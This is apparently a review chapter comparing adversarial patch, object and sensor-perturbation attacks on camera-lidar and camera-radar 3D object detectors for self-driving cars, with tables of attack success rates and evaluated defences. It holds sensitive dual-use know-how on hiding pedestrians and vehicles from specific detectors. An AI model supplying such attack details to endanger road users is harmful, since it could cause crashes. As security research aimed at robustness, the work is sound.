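The models differ both in how image features reach the detection stage and in the network that produces those features.

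| Model | Fusion | Route of the image features | Image network | Sensitive area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | Feature-level | Cross-attention | ResNet | Objects |
| DeepInteraction | Feature-level | Cross-attention | ResNet | Objects |
| UVTR | Feature-level | Projection into a shared 3D grid | ResNet | Objects |
| PointAugmenting | Point decoration | Attachment to lidar points | Convolutional | Objects |
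| BEVFusion-MIT | BEV | Projection onto a top-down grid | Swin Transformer | Whole image |
| BEVFusion-PKU | BEV | Projection onto a top-down grid | Swin Transformer | Whole image |
| BEVFormer | None (camera only) | Attention from the top-down grid | ResNet | Objects |

The route image features take into the fusion doesn't explain the difference in sensitivity. Cross-attention could carry information from one part of the image to a detection elsewhere, yet both models that fuse with it are object-sensitive. Projection is more local. BEVFusion-MIT projects each image feature to grid cells along its own line of sight, so a patch on the road should have little direct effect on a pedestrian off to one side.

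Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to an earlier step, the extraction of image features. ResNet is a convolutional network that mostly works with windows of 3 by 3 pixels and so concentrates on local detail. Swin Transformer uses self-attention to relate distant parts of the image, so the patch can already have some influence on the features at the pedestrian's pixels before the software projects them onto the grid.

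Comparing the six fusion models wasn't enough to establish this, because both BEV models use Swin Transformer and none of the others does. Cheng and colleagues therefore retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet, and its sensitivity map became more concentrated on objects. Global sensitivity thus seems to depend heavily on the image backbone, which can be replaced, and not only on BEV fusion. However, they compared only the maps and did not report how well the retrained model withstood a road patch.

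The models also differ in the detection head, the part that outputs the boxes. Cheng and colleagues describe heads that start from queries, vectors that each lead to one possible object. UVTR learns its queries in training, whereas both BEVFusion models derive theirs from the fused features, so in those models an altered image can affect where the head searches for objects. This difference is probably not the main cause of global sensitivity, since changing only the image network was enough to narrow the map.

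### Results for each model

For the road test, Cheng and colleagues used a nuScenes recording of a car waiting at a traffic light. They computed a 2 by 2.5 metre patch positioned 7 metres ahead, using the first 245 frames, and tested it on the other 245. In the second test, a one-square-metre patch covered about a ninth of the rear of a vehicle ahead, and the score was the detector's average confidence in that vehicle. They computed a separate patch for each model.

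| Model | mAP, road clean | mAP, road patched | Target score, clean | Target score, patched | Target score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 | 89% |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 | 83% |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 | 79% |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 | 76% |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 | 69% |
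| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 | 76% |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 | 90% |

The paper's abstract reports a fall in mAP from 0.824 to 0.353 and a fall in a target's score from 0.728 to 0.156. The mAP figures are for BEVFusion-PKU alone, the model that the road patch damaged most, while the target scores are averages over all six fusion models.

On the patched road, BEVFusion-PKU did worse than BEVFormer, the camera-only model, even with intact lidar data. BEVFusion-MIT did only slightly better than BEVFormer. Average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.99 to 0.34 in BEVFusion-MIT, that model's largest drop for any object class, and from 0.99 to 0.24 in BEVFusion-PKU, nearly its largest. The other four fusion models kept their full advantage over BEVFormer.

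When the patch was on the vehicle, lidar did little to preserve the target's detection score in any of the fusion models. They kept between 11% and 31% of the original score, compared with 10% for BEVFormer, the camera-only detector, and TransFusion's final score was lower than BEVFormer's. Cheng and colleagues count a box as a detection only if its score reaches 0.3, and the target's average score fell below that for every model. Lidar still helped with the other objects in the scene, on which the fusion models' mAP stayed between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with 0.57 for BEVFormer.

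Each half of the table comes from a single scene, and the second half from a single target vehicle. Large effects, such as the difference between the BEVFusion models and the rest on the patched road, are probably real. The gap between 0.070 and 0.219 is much weaker evidence of which model is safer, particularly because each model was attacked with its own patch.

The effect also depends on distance. A larger road patch, 3 by 5 metres, reduced BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by 59% to 71% at 7 to 9 metres, but by only 9% at 9.5 metres and almost nothing at 10. Cheng and colleagues tested patches on a vehicle against DeepInteraction in a driving simulator. A one-metre square patch reduced the target's score by 78% at 15 metres. A half-metre square patch reduced it by 79% at 5 metres, 37% at 10 and 4% at 15.

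Cheng and colleagues also printed the road patch for BEVFusion-PKU and photographed it with three volunteers standing where pedestrians stood in a nuScenes recording. They replaced the front camera's images in 30 frames with these photographs and kept the recorded lidar data. The pedestrians' average score was 0.672 without the patch and 0.217 with it. The attack therefore still worked after the patch was printed and photographed, but the test did not include scanning the patch with lidar or driving a vehicle towards it.

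### The record on point decoration

PointAugmenting failed to detect the patched vehicle even though the lidar points on it hadn't changed. The image features attached to those points overrode the shape they traced, as the design suggested they might. The road patch barely affected the model, perhaps because its convolutional image network keeps most of a patch's influence nearby.

Cheng and colleagues only tried to hide objects, so they did not test the prediction that an altered image can relabel lidar points but not add any. That prediction doesn't apply to a related design they describe, which projects image pixels into space as virtual points and mixes them with the real lidar points. In that design, an altered image can directly change the point cloud. They expect the virtual points to be the most vulnerable part, but did not attack such a model.

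Only one attack study seems to have tested point decoration, and it used one model, one road scene and one target vehicle. None of the other experiments described so far attacks a point-decorating detector. PointPainting, the usual example of the design, was not tested in any of the experiments.

### Why image attacks defeat detectors that favour lidar

Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, earlier examined how an image attack can defeat a detector that relies mainly on lidar. They had full access to the model, AVOD, and attacked it on KITTI by changing only the image. Faint changes to the pixels hid 94% of the vehicles that AVOD had detected and 97% of the pedestrians and cyclists. Attempts to create a false vehicle succeeded 89% of the time, even though Park and colleagues had removed every candidate box that contained no lidar points. A single patch, computed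 to fit on any vehicle, hid 64% of them, while patches of random noise hid none.

To find out which sensor AVOD relies on, Park and colleagues took 600 recorded frames and paired the image from each with the lidar scan from each of the other frames, so that the two sensors showed different streets. AVOD still drew 91% of the boxes correctly according to the lidar. Park and colleagues note that this is contrary to what Wang and colleagues found with their YOLO-based detectors. They believe this is because those detectors combined existing networks and were not designed for fusion from the start.

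Park and colleagues conclude that the image is an "Achilles' heel". Detection relies mostly on lidar, but lidar isn't sufficient by itself, so an attacker can use the image to override it.

The swap test and the attacks measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A photograph of the wrong street is still an ordinary photograph, so its image features are of ordinary size and the lidar evidence usually outweighs them. An attacker can calculate pixel values that push the features much further in a harmful direction. As in the linear model used earlier, the camera's contribution on normal data doesn't measure how much damage an attack through the camera can do.

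Creating a false object was harder than hiding a real one. The median change per pixel was more than 1.3 for creating an object and about 0.28 for hiding one, in the same units. Park and colleagues take this as further evidence that AVOD favours lidar.

### What lidar adds to bird's-eye-view detectors

Lidar gives BEV detectors much more protection against faint changes to the image than against Cheng and colleagues' patches. In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a single-step white-box attack to alter every pixel by up to 8 of 255 intensity levels. BEVFusion's NDS fell from 71.4 to 61.4, while BEVFormer's fell from 47.9 to 17.3. BEVFusion under attack still scored higher than BEVFormer did on clean images.

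The worst possible drop is probably larger than 10 points, because a single step is a crude way to search for a harmful change. Some models' scores even rose slightly as the allowed change grew. Zhu and colleagues also found BEVFusion vulnerable when they altered both the image and the point cloud.

The same tests suggest that the top-down grid may be a weakness. The BEV detectors usually lost more under attack than comparable detectors without a grid, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to redundant features in the grid. Of the two fusion models, BEVFusion also lost more mAP to random image noise (from 68.5 to 63.4) than TransFusion did (from 67.2 to 65.9). However, *SABER* (2025), which describes an attack on camera-only BEV detectors, cites earlier studies as finding that BEV grids generally make detectors more robust to changes in the flat image.

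BEVFusion loses surprisingly little accuracy when its cameras are switched off. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which tests natural faults rather than attacks, setting every camera pixel to zero lowered BEVFusion's mAP from 0.685 to 0.625, a loss of 9%. Keeping the cameras but removing all lidar points outside the front quarter of the view lowered it to 0.079. With no lidar points at all, none of the fusion models tested could detect anything.

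In Cheng and colleagues' road test, the patch reduced BEVFusion-MIT's mAP by 38%. The two figures come from different test data, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a misleading image can do much more harm than no image. If so, a system that detected the attack and ignored the camera could recover most of its accuracy. It wouldn't recover all of it, since a version of BEVFusion trained on lidar alone reached an mAP of 0.647, somewhat better than the fusion model with black images. Simulated darkness likewise reduced the fusion model's NDS to 0.679, below the lidar-only version's 0.693.

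### A traffic cone in front of two fusion models

A more recent attack allows a fairer comparison between fusion models because it covers many scenes and is held to the same limit against every model. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) digitally placed a traffic cone 6.5 metres ahead of the vehicle in nuScenes recordings and altered the cone's surface colours to hide it. The attack was white-box and used a separate colouring for each detector. The test used 181 placements in which BEVFusion, DeepInteraction and BEVFormer all detected the unaltered cone.

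The cone's average score fell by 87% in BEVFormer, 76% in DeepInteraction and 15% in BEVFusion when colour changes were limited to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the cone's lidar returns were unchanged. Lidar therefore preserved most of BEVFusion's score but little of DeepInteraction's. Raising the limit to 0.40 increased the losses to 95% for DeepInteraction and 17% for BEVFusion.

Cui and colleagues then also altered the cone's shape by up to 10 centimetres, which changed its lidar returns. To separate the two sensors' contributions, they gave each detector the altered cone through one sensor and the original through the other. The table shows how often the cone's score fell below 0.3.

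| Sensor data showing the altered cone | DeepInteraction | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 181 of 181 | 44 of 180 |
| Lidar only | 51 of 181 | 116 of 180 |
| Both | 181 of 181 | 148 of 180 |

DeepInteraction is easier to attack through the camera and BEVFusion through the lidar, although both combine learned features from the two sensors. In Cheng and colleagues' vehicle test, the patch also affected DeepInteraction more, lowering the target's score by 83%, compared with 69% for BEVFusion-MIT. The difference was much smaller in this test, perhaps because a patch that can take any colour gives the attacker more freedom than a cone with limited changes.

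BEVFusion resisted changes confined to the cone's surface quite well, but a patch on the road could hide objects it didn't touch. A test that altered only the target would miss this weakness.

All of these attacks on BEV fusion hid objects or lowered overall accuracy. They did not test whether an altered image could place a false object on an empty part of the grid.

### Defences

Park and colleagues tried several defences on AVOD, including two that Kim and Ghosh had designed for random noise in one sensor. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

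| Version of AVOD | Hiding an object | Creating an object |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94% | 89% |
| Trained on fog, snow and other distortions | 92% | 85% |
| Trained on the more harmful single-sensor noise | 87% | 81% |
| Same training, with a learned fusion layer | 80% | 39% |
| Adversarial training | 63% | 51% |

Training that almost eliminated AVOD's weakness to random noise did little against calculated changes. The learned fusion layer helped considerably against false objects, but most attempts to hide an object still succeeded. Adversarial training was the best defence against hiding objects, but it reduced accuracy on clean data, as did both of Kim and Ghosh's methods.

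For BEV fusion, Cheng and colleagues recommend a ResNet as the image network. This might protect against patches on the road, but it wouldn't stop patches on the target, which worked against every ResNet-based model they tested.

Recent defences for BEV detectors mostly focus on camera-only models. In *RESBev*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) predict the current top-down grid from the previous one and the vehicle's own motion, then use the prediction to select which of the current features to trust. They chose to repair the grid after a test with noisy images, where doing so gave an intersection over union of 31.6%, compared with 16.4% for repairing the image features and 18.7% for repairing the final output. They evaluated the defence against three standard white-box attacks on four camera-only models. BEVFusion also has a top-down grid, so the method might carry over, but neither it nor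 any similar defence appears to have been tested on BEV fusion under attack.

A patch that stays in view could weaken this kind of defence, because it also affects the earlier frames. Cui and colleagues measured this effect in BEVFormer, which also uses past frames. They kept the current image fixed and found that the altered cone's average score was 0.239 when the earlier frames showed the original cone and 0.103 when they showed the altered one. Zhuo and colleagues train with corrupted earlier frames, which may reduce the problem.

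## Cascaded and feature-level fusion when one object reaches both sensors

A printed patch mainly changes the camera image, but a solid object also reflects lidar pulses. An attacker can therefore choose the object's colours to affect the camera data and its shape to affect the lidar data. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) used such an object to compare a cascaded detector with a feature-level one. They added it digitally to car roofs in KITTI recordings and measured how often the car underneath disappeared from the output. They did not build the object or test it on a road.

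### Two detectors and two versions of the attack

The cascaded detector was Frustum PointNet, which used camera boxes drawn by YOLOv3, a standard 2D detector. The feature-level detector was EPNet. The attacks were white-box and started from a sphere 80 centimetres across, and an optimiser then adjusted its shape and colours. For each detector, a single object for all cars was computed using 3,712 frames and tested on another 3,769.

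An attacker can trace the effect of shape and colour through EPNet to its final scores, so Abdelfattah and colleagues optimised both together. *Survey and Systematization of 3D Object Detection Models and Methods* (2022) notes that Frustum PointNet's modular structure rules out end-to-end prediction. This prevents joint optimisation, so Abdelfattah and colleagues attacked that model in two steps. They first gave its lidar network correct camera boxes and chose a shape that lowered the network's scores for points on the car. They then chose colours that lowered YOLOv3's confidence that a car was present.

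The size limits also differed. The object for Frustum PointNet had to fit inside an 80-centimetre cube, while the one for EPNet could be up to 120 centimetres long and wide and 80 high, which is 2.25 times the volume. Abdelfattah and colleagues allowed the larger object because EPNet processes the whole scene, not only the points in a frustum.

The table shows the share of previously detected cars that each detector lost. A car counts as lost if no predicted box overlaps it with an intersection over union above 0.7.

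| Object on the roof | Frustum PointNet (cascaded) | EPNet (feature-level) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey sphere | 24.4% | 5.5% |
| Optimised shape only | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| Optimised colours only | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| Optimised shape and colours | 55.6% | 63.2% |

The full attack hid more than half the cars from both detectors, but the effect of a plain sphere differed greatly between them. The plain sphere alone hid nearly a quarter of the cars from Frustum PointNet. Optimisation added 31 percentage points, compared with 58 for EPNet.

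Abdelfattah and colleagues suggest that Frustum PointNet is sensitive to any roof object because its lidar networks train on narrow regions that contain little besides the car. Retraining it on cars with roof boxes would test this explanation. If the explanation is right, part of the 55.6% comes from a gap in the training data that ordinary luggage could also expose.

Frustum PointNet probably still predicted a box for many of the cars counted as hidden. It is designed on the assumption that every frustum contains a car, and its recall stayed high when Abdelfattah and colleagues required less overlap. The 0.7 overlap threshold is strict. If a predicted box is perfect except for a 75-centimetre shift along a 4-metre car, the intersection over union is (4 − 0.75)/(4 + 0.75), or 0.68, and the car counts as hidden. A driving system would respond very differently to a slightly misplaced car than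 to no car.

*Towards Universal Physical Attacks On Cascaded Camera-Lidar 3D Object Detection Models* (2021), an earlier paper by Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues, reports that the attack reduced Frustum PointNet's ability to detect a car by nearly 73%. That figure is the relative fall in average precision at medium difficulty, from 83.6 to 22.7 out of 100, not the share of cars that the attack hid.

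### How a cascade fails at its first stage

Frustum PointNet can't detect a car that its camera detector misses, even if the lidar recorded it clearly. Qi and colleagues acknowledged this limitation when they introduced the design, after finding that their 2D detector sometimes missed objects in poor light or behind obstructions. Park and colleagues left Frustum PointNet out of their experiments on image attacks because they considered it "trivially vulnerable" to any attack that works on a 2D detector.

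A joint attack has two chances to succeed against a cascade. Suppose the altered colours make the system lose a share a of the cars, the altered shape makes it lose a share b, and the two kinds of failure are independent. The total share lost is then

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

With a = 0.428 and b = 0.342, the formula gives 62%. The measured rate was 55.6%, so the two attacks apparently tended to hide the same cars. The formula also implies that a cascade is no safer than its weaker stage, since even a perfect lidar stage (b = 0) would leave 42.8% of the cars hidden.

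The size of a depends on the camera detector. Qi and colleagues used a 2D detector other than YOLOv3, and their design accepts any 2D detector. A more robust one could lower the attack's success rate without changing the fusion. Training can also help. Abdelfattah and colleagues credit some of Frustum PointNet's resistance on easy cars to its being trained on randomly shifted and resized camera boxes, which prepared the lidar networks for imperfect boxes.

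A second source of proposals would remove the single point of failure. Qi and colleagues showed that the same lidar networks can also process regions proposed from a top-down lidar map, and that combining these with the camera's proposals improved detection. With both sources, a car missing from the camera's list could still reach the lidar networks, but the system would behave more like an "either" rule and risk detecting more false objects. Abdelfattah and colleagues did not test this combined version.

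### Separating colour from shape

Abdelfattah and colleagues conclude that the image contributed more to the attack on both designs. The evidence for EPNet is strong, since optimising the shape alone hid barely more cars than a plain sphere did, while optimising the colours alone hid nearly half of them.

On Frustum PointNet, colours alone hid more cars than shape alone, but shape did more damage to average precision on easy cars, lowering it from 91.2 to 37.4, compared with 50.7 for colours. On hard cars, colours did more damage, lowering average precision to 31.1, compared with 39.1 for shape. The shape-only scores are identical to those in the earlier paper, although the scores without an attack changed, so Abdelfattah and colleagues may not have recalculated the shape-only scores with the newer scoring method.

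The separate tests of shape and colour also used different procedures for the two models. For Frustum PointNet, the object appeared only in the data from the sensor under test. The colours-only test therefore excluded the disturbance that any roof object causes in the lidar data, and the shape-only test used correct camera boxes. For EPNet, the object appeared in both sensors' data in both tests, first as an optimised shape in plain grey and then as a sphere with optimised colours.

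One likely reason for the image's larger effect is that the object covers many pixels but returns few lidar points, so the attacker can manipulate more values in the image. EPNet also proposes a box from each lidar point it assigns to a car, and a change of shape has to suppress all of these boxes. This fits the lidar spoofing experiment by Hallyburton and colleagues, in which EPNet was the exception when the attack aimed to hide a real car.

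Optimising the object's shape made the attack on EPNet more effective when the colours were also optimised. Adding an optimised shape to optimised colours raised the success rate from 48.6% to 63.2%, compared with the 52% expected if the shape and colour attacks succeeded independently. The altered features from the two sensors may reinforce each other inside the shared network. But the joint object could also grow wider than the sphere in the colours-only test, giving the attacker a larger coloured surface, so some of the extra success may come through the camera.

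### A second feature-level detector

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) ran a similar roof-object attack on MMF, a feature-level detector with separate camera and lidar branches. MMF projects image features into three-dimensional space, fuses them with the lidar features and draws boxes on a top-down view. They tested the attack on KITTI and on XENITH, their own set of recordings from North American cities, which contains 77,818 vehicle samples. The object could be up to 1.6 metres wide and one metre high. As in the KITTI comparison, they computed one object for all cars and rendered it digitally.

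They also attacked a lidar-only detector. In the table, "hidden" is the share of detected vehicles that disappeared, and "false" is the share of attacks that created at least one false vehicle.

| Detector and attack | KITTI: hidden | KITTI: false | XENITH: hidden | XENITH: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar-only detector, lidar attack | 31.9% | 4.8% | 23.8% | 10.7% |
| MMF, random object | 5.7% | 2.0% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
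| MMF, lidar attack | 8.0% | 2.4% | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| MMF, image attack | 26.1% | 3.4% | 42.8% | 10.8% |
| MMF, joint attack | 32.8% | 4.4% | 43.2% | 11.8% |

On KITTI, the image attack alone hid four-fifths as many vehicles as the joint attack, and on XENITH it hid almost as many. These rows don't separate the effect of colour from that of shape, because both sensors recorded the object in every test and the rows differ in which sensor's branch guided the optimisation. The image attack could apparently change the object's shape too, since shape affects the pixels.

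Adding a camera protected the detector against an attack designed for lidar, reducing the share of vehicles hidden on KITTI from 31.9% to 8.0%. But the camera also gave the attacker a second input to manipulate. Attacking both inputs hid far more vehicles from MMF than were hidden from the lidar-only detector on XENITH, and about as many on KITTI. Tu and colleagues claim that image input makes the model more vulnerable, but their results support this well only on XENITH.

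EPNet shows a similar pattern when compared with PointRCNN, a lidar-only detector that also generates boxes from individual points. Abdelfattah and colleagues cite an earlier roof-object attack that hid 32.3% of cars from PointRCNN. Their own shape-only attack hid 5.9% of cars from EPNet, and their joint attack hid 63.2%. The objects came from different studies, so the figures show only roughly how much the camera helped or hurt.

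### False vehicles far from the object

The object on the roof also made MMF report vehicles at distant locations where there were none. The cause is the same range ambiguity that the frustum attack exploits through lidar. When MMF projects the object's strong image features into 3D space, they spread along a cone behind the object and can dominate the lidar features there.

Tu and colleagues identify two ways a distant lidar point can receive features from the wrong object. First, the image network mixes information from neighbouring pixels, so the roof object influences features outside its outline. Second, the camera captures a whole image at once while the lidar turns continuously, so the projection is slightly out of date for some points. An error of a few pixels can match a lidar point to an object tens of metres in front of it.

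This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether an altered image can create a false object in a top-down detector, but it doesn't show that the image can do so without lidar points nearby. Adding the camera also didn't make false vehicles much more common overall, since joint attacks on MMF produced them about as often as lidar attacks did on the lidar-only detector.

### What adversarial training recovered

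Tu and colleagues trained MMF on a roof object that they kept updating as the model learned. On XENITH, this lowered the attack's overall success rate, which counts both hidden and false vehicles, from 49.8% to 15.0%. Adding feature denoising, which inserts layers that smooth out irregularities in the image features, lowered it further to 10.8%. With both methods, average precision on clean data fell only from 84.6 to 84.0. Compressing the images as JPEGs, a simpler defence, made almost no difference.

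Most of the recovery came from a drop in hidden vehicles. With both methods, their share fell from 43.2% to 3.6%, below the 5.1% that a random object hid from the original model. The rate of false vehicles fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. Tu and colleagues attribute the remaining false vehicles partly to wrong matches between pixels and lidar points, which more training on hostile objects doesn't correct.

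Clean accuracy fell only slightly, whereas in the YOLOv4 experiments training on whole-image attacks reduced early fusion's mAP by almost half. Tu and colleagues trained against a much narrower attack, one object on a roof, and caution that the protection may not extend to other attacks.

### What the comparison shows about architecture

Abdelfattah and colleagues' experiment confirms that neither design reliably detects a car when one object affects both sensors. It provides little evidence about which design is more robust, because the object's size and the optimisation procedure also differed between the two detectors. Tu and colleagues found that larger objects were more effective, so the larger size limit may have made the attack on EPNet more effective. Optimising shape and colour in separate steps may have made the attack on Frustum PointNet less effective. Abdelfattah and colleagues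 also did not report how well each object worked against the other detector.

Cui and colleagues' tests on a traffic cone show how much the choice of attack can matter. They compared two ways of optimising the cone's shape, with its colours fixed, against DeepInteraction and BEVFusion: their own method and their adaptation of an earlier one, MSF-ADV. The table gives the share of detected cones that each attack hid.

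| Shape-only attack | DeepInteraction | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| MSF-ADV, adapted | 72.5% | 3.0% |
| Cui and colleagues' method | 33.8% | 60.2% |

BEVFusion seems almost immune under the first method but is the more vulnerable of the two detectors under the second, even though neither detector changed. The gap between 55.6% and 63.2% in the roof-object experiment is far smaller than these differences, and a stronger attack on either detector could reverse or widen it.

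Cui and colleagues' altered cone did more damage to BEVFusion through the lidar than through the image, so the image is not always the weaker input.

No later study appears to have compared cascaded and feature-level fusion using an object that both sensors detect. Hallyburton and colleagues tested both designs, but only with false lidar points, and other researchers have used solid objects to attack Apollo or systems that add radar. Interest in cascades may have declined, since most newer fusion models combine features, according to Cheng and colleagues.

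## Measurements of camera–radar fusion

Radar is much more common than lidar on ordinary cars, but researchers have paid less attention to attacks on systems that combine radar with a camera. The main evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested five published camera–radar models, two that detect objects in 3D and three that estimate the distance to whatever each pixel shows. *Robustness Analysis of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion Algorithms Under Adversarial Attacks*, a 2025 poster by Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, had reported preliminary blur results from the project.

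All the tests are black-box, use nuScenes recordings and change one sensor's data at a time. Three of the eight image perturbations are ordinary blurs that imitate a dirty lens. Four imitate the motion blur an attacker can cause by disturbing the camera's stabiliser with sound. The last, LensAttack, imitates an extra lens in front of the camera. The three radar perturbations give points the wrong range, add false points or remove real ones.

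### How the models use radar

Radar points are hard to match with pixels. *CRN* (Kim, Shin et al., 2023) reports that a radar frame in nuScenes typically has 180 times fewer points than a lidar frame, and that the points carry no height. Radar beams are also much wider than a pixel, so a return often lands on the wrong part of the image. Each model therefore needs a way to decide which returns to use and where.

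Long, Kumar and colleagues, in *RADIANT*, start from a complete camera detector and leave it unchanged. A second network receives the radar points together with features from the camera network, and predicts how far each return lies from the centre of its object. The software pairs a radar estimate with a camera box if they agree on the class of object and

‖(u_c, v_c) − (u_r, v_r)‖ < T_p and |z_c − z_r| < T_d

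Here (u, v) is the predicted centre in the image, z is the predicted depth, and the subscripts c and r stand for camera and radar. T_p and T_d are fixed thresholds. A small network then gives each pair a weight α between 0 and 1. If at least one weight is high enough, the box's depth becomes the weighted average of the radar depths. Otherwise, it stays at the camera's estimate. Suppose the camera's estimate for a car is 30 metres, and two matching radar estimates are 27 and 26 metres, with weights of 0.9 and 0.6. The new depth is (0.9 × 27 + 0.6 × 26)/1.5, or 26.6 metres.

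RADIANT's structure therefore prevents false radar data from adding or deleting a box. The data also can't move a box by more than T_d, because every radar depth in the average is within T_d of the camera's depth. Zhou and colleagues class RADIANT as mid-level fusion, but these limits resemble those of decision-level fusion. A camera attack has no such limits, because an altered image affects both the boxes and the radar network.

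CRN, the other detector, is a BEV fusion model that uses radar twice. It first uses radar to place image features on the top-down grid:

F = Conv[C ⊗ D; C ⊗ O]

C contains the image features, D contains the depth probabilities that the network estimates from the image, and O contains the probabilities that radar detects something at each distance. The operation ⊗ spreads each image feature along its line of sight in proportion to the probabilities, once using D and once using O, and a convolution combines the two results. A radar return at 20 metres therefore strengthens the image features placed at 20 metres. CRN then uses learned attention weights to combine the camera grid with a separate grid of radar features. It has no fixed rule for rejecting a radar point.

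CRN detects objects much more accurately when it uses radar as well as estimated depth to place image features. In a test of a smaller version, Kim and colleagues measured an mAP of 0.332 with estimated depth alone, 0.243 with radar alone, and 0.448 with both.

*Radar-Camera Pixel Depth Association for Depth Completion* (Long, Morris and colleagues, 2021) introduces the depth estimator RC-PDA. Its first network estimates the probability that each pixel around a projected radar return has the same depth as the return. A second network receives the image and a stack of partial depth maps, each limited to depths above a certain confidence. If a parked van hides the object that produced a return from the camera, none of the nearby pixels should match the return's depth, so the return gets low confidence everywhere.

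Singh, Ba and colleagues (2023) introduced Cam&mmWave in *Depth Estimation From Camera Image and mmWave Radar Point Cloud*. It also matches each radar return to likely pixels. A gate then uses the confidence of the match to control how the network combines radar and camera features.

*Depth Estimation from Monocular Images and Sparse radar using Deep Ordinal Regression* (Lo and Vandewalle, 2021) adds radar data to DORN, originally a camera-only depth estimator, through late feature fusion. Lo and Vandewalle stretch each radar return into a vertical line between 0.25 and 2 metres high, rather than having the model learn to match returns to pixels. Their best version also removes radar points that conflict with the model's own depth prediction.

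In most of these models, the image helps determine how much weight the radar data get. This is useful if the radar data are false, but it could make errors worse if the image is false. If blur shifts RADIANT's camera depth by more than T_d, correct radar estimates no longer match the box, and the system discards them even though the camera depth is wrong. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

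### Blurred images and the two detectors

Strong vertical blur lowered mAP from 0.363 to 0.272 in RADIANT and from 0.473 to 0.354 in CRN, a 25% loss in each. The table gives the share of mAP lost at the weakest and strongest settings of each perturbation.

| Image perturbation | RADIANT, weakest | CRN, weakest | RADIANT, strongest | CRN, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 7% | 7% | 25% | 25% |
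| Median blur | 20% | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Bilateral blur | 7% | 6% | 21% | 21% |
| Vertical motion blur | 20% | 14% | 25% | 25% |
| Horizontal motion blur | 15% | 14% | 25% | 25% |
| Radial motion blur | 24% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| Rotational motion blur | 23% | 21% | 25% | 24% |
| LensAttack | 14% | 8% | 26% | 23% |

The two detectors are very different, but many kinds of blur cost them the same share of their accuracy, probably because Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images, while both detectors also receive images from five other cameras. Once the front image is useless, more blur can't do much more harm. The scores did level off. Raising the vertical blur from the middle to the strongest setting left RADIANT at 0.272 and lowered CRN only from 0.361 to 0.354.

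If the front camera accounted for a sixth of the accuracy, losing it would reduce accuracy by 17%. BEVDepth, a camera-only detector, lost 17% of its average precision for cars when Kim and colleagues removed one camera view at random. CRN lost only 9% in the same test, but they had trained it to cope with missing inputs. The 25% loss in the blur tests may mean that the front view contains more than its share of the objects, or that a blurred image misleads a detector more than a missing one. Replacing the front image with a black one would help distinguish these explanations.

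The 25% figure therefore mostly measures how much of the test depends on the front camera, and the tie between the detectors is weak evidence about which is more robust. The weakest settings are more informative because the scores hadn't yet levelled off. CRN lost a smaller share of its score than RADIANT at all eight of these settings, though sometimes only by a fraction of a percentage point. The way the detectors fuse radar may not be the cause, since they also differ in their image networks and use of earlier frames.

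Kim and colleagues' tests show what happens when a whole sensor type fails. They measured average precision for cars, out of 100.

| Detector | All inputs | All cameras off | All radars off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRN (camera and radar) | 68.8 | 12.8 | 43.8 |
| BEVFusion (camera–radar version) | 63.9 | 14.3 | 34.4 |
| BEVDepth (camera only) | 49.4 | 0 | 49.4 |
| CenterPoint (radar only) | 30.6 | 30.6 | 0 |

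With its cameras off, CRN did much worse than a detector trained on radar alone, and with its radars off, it did worse than BEVDepth. A system that ran BEVDepth and CenterPoint separately, and switched to whichever still had data, would beat both fusion models after either failure. The system would need to detect which sensor had failed, and it is much easier to detect a camera that has stopped sending data than one that is sending an adversarial image.

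It would also give up a lot of accuracy in normal use, where CRN does far better than either single-sensor detector. Radar would not be an adequate backup for every kind of object either. Kim and colleagues list a radar-only detector with an mAP of 0.049 across all classes on the nuScenes test set.

### False radar data

The radar perturbations did much less damage. A range error of 200% puts the return from a car 20 metres away off by 40 metres, so the car could appear to be 60 metres away. The table shows the loss of mAP for the two detectors and the increase in mean depth error for the three depth estimators at the strongest setting of each radar perturbation.

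| Radar perturbation | RADIANT | CRN | RC-PDA | Cam&mmWave | DORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200% range error | −4% | −8% | +21% | +13% | +17% |
| 70% of points removed | −3% | −3% | +4% | +3% | +2% |
| 50% more points, all false | −2% | −7% | +2% | +2% | +1% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' dependence on the camera and to how they filter, match or down-weight radar points. Wrong ranges degrade depth estimates more because depth estimators use radar distances directly in their output.

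This account fits RADIANT well but CRN less well. In RADIANT, a radar estimate that is tens of metres out will usually fail the depth test, so the box keeps the camera's depth. CRN doesn't generate camera boxes first and then look for matching radar points, so it has to rely on learned weights for protection. That may be why range errors and false points harm CRN more than RADIANT.

The losses are also small because radar added little accuracy. On the nuScenes test set, RADIANT scores 0.380, which is 0.020 more than its camera detector alone. The 200% range error removed 0.015, three-quarters of that gain. CRN scores 0.575, compared with 0.520 for BEVDepth with the same image network. The range error lowered CRN's score to 0.530, removing about four-fifths of the difference. It also raised CRN's average position error from 0.416 to 0.453 metres, slightly worse than BEVDepth's 0.445.

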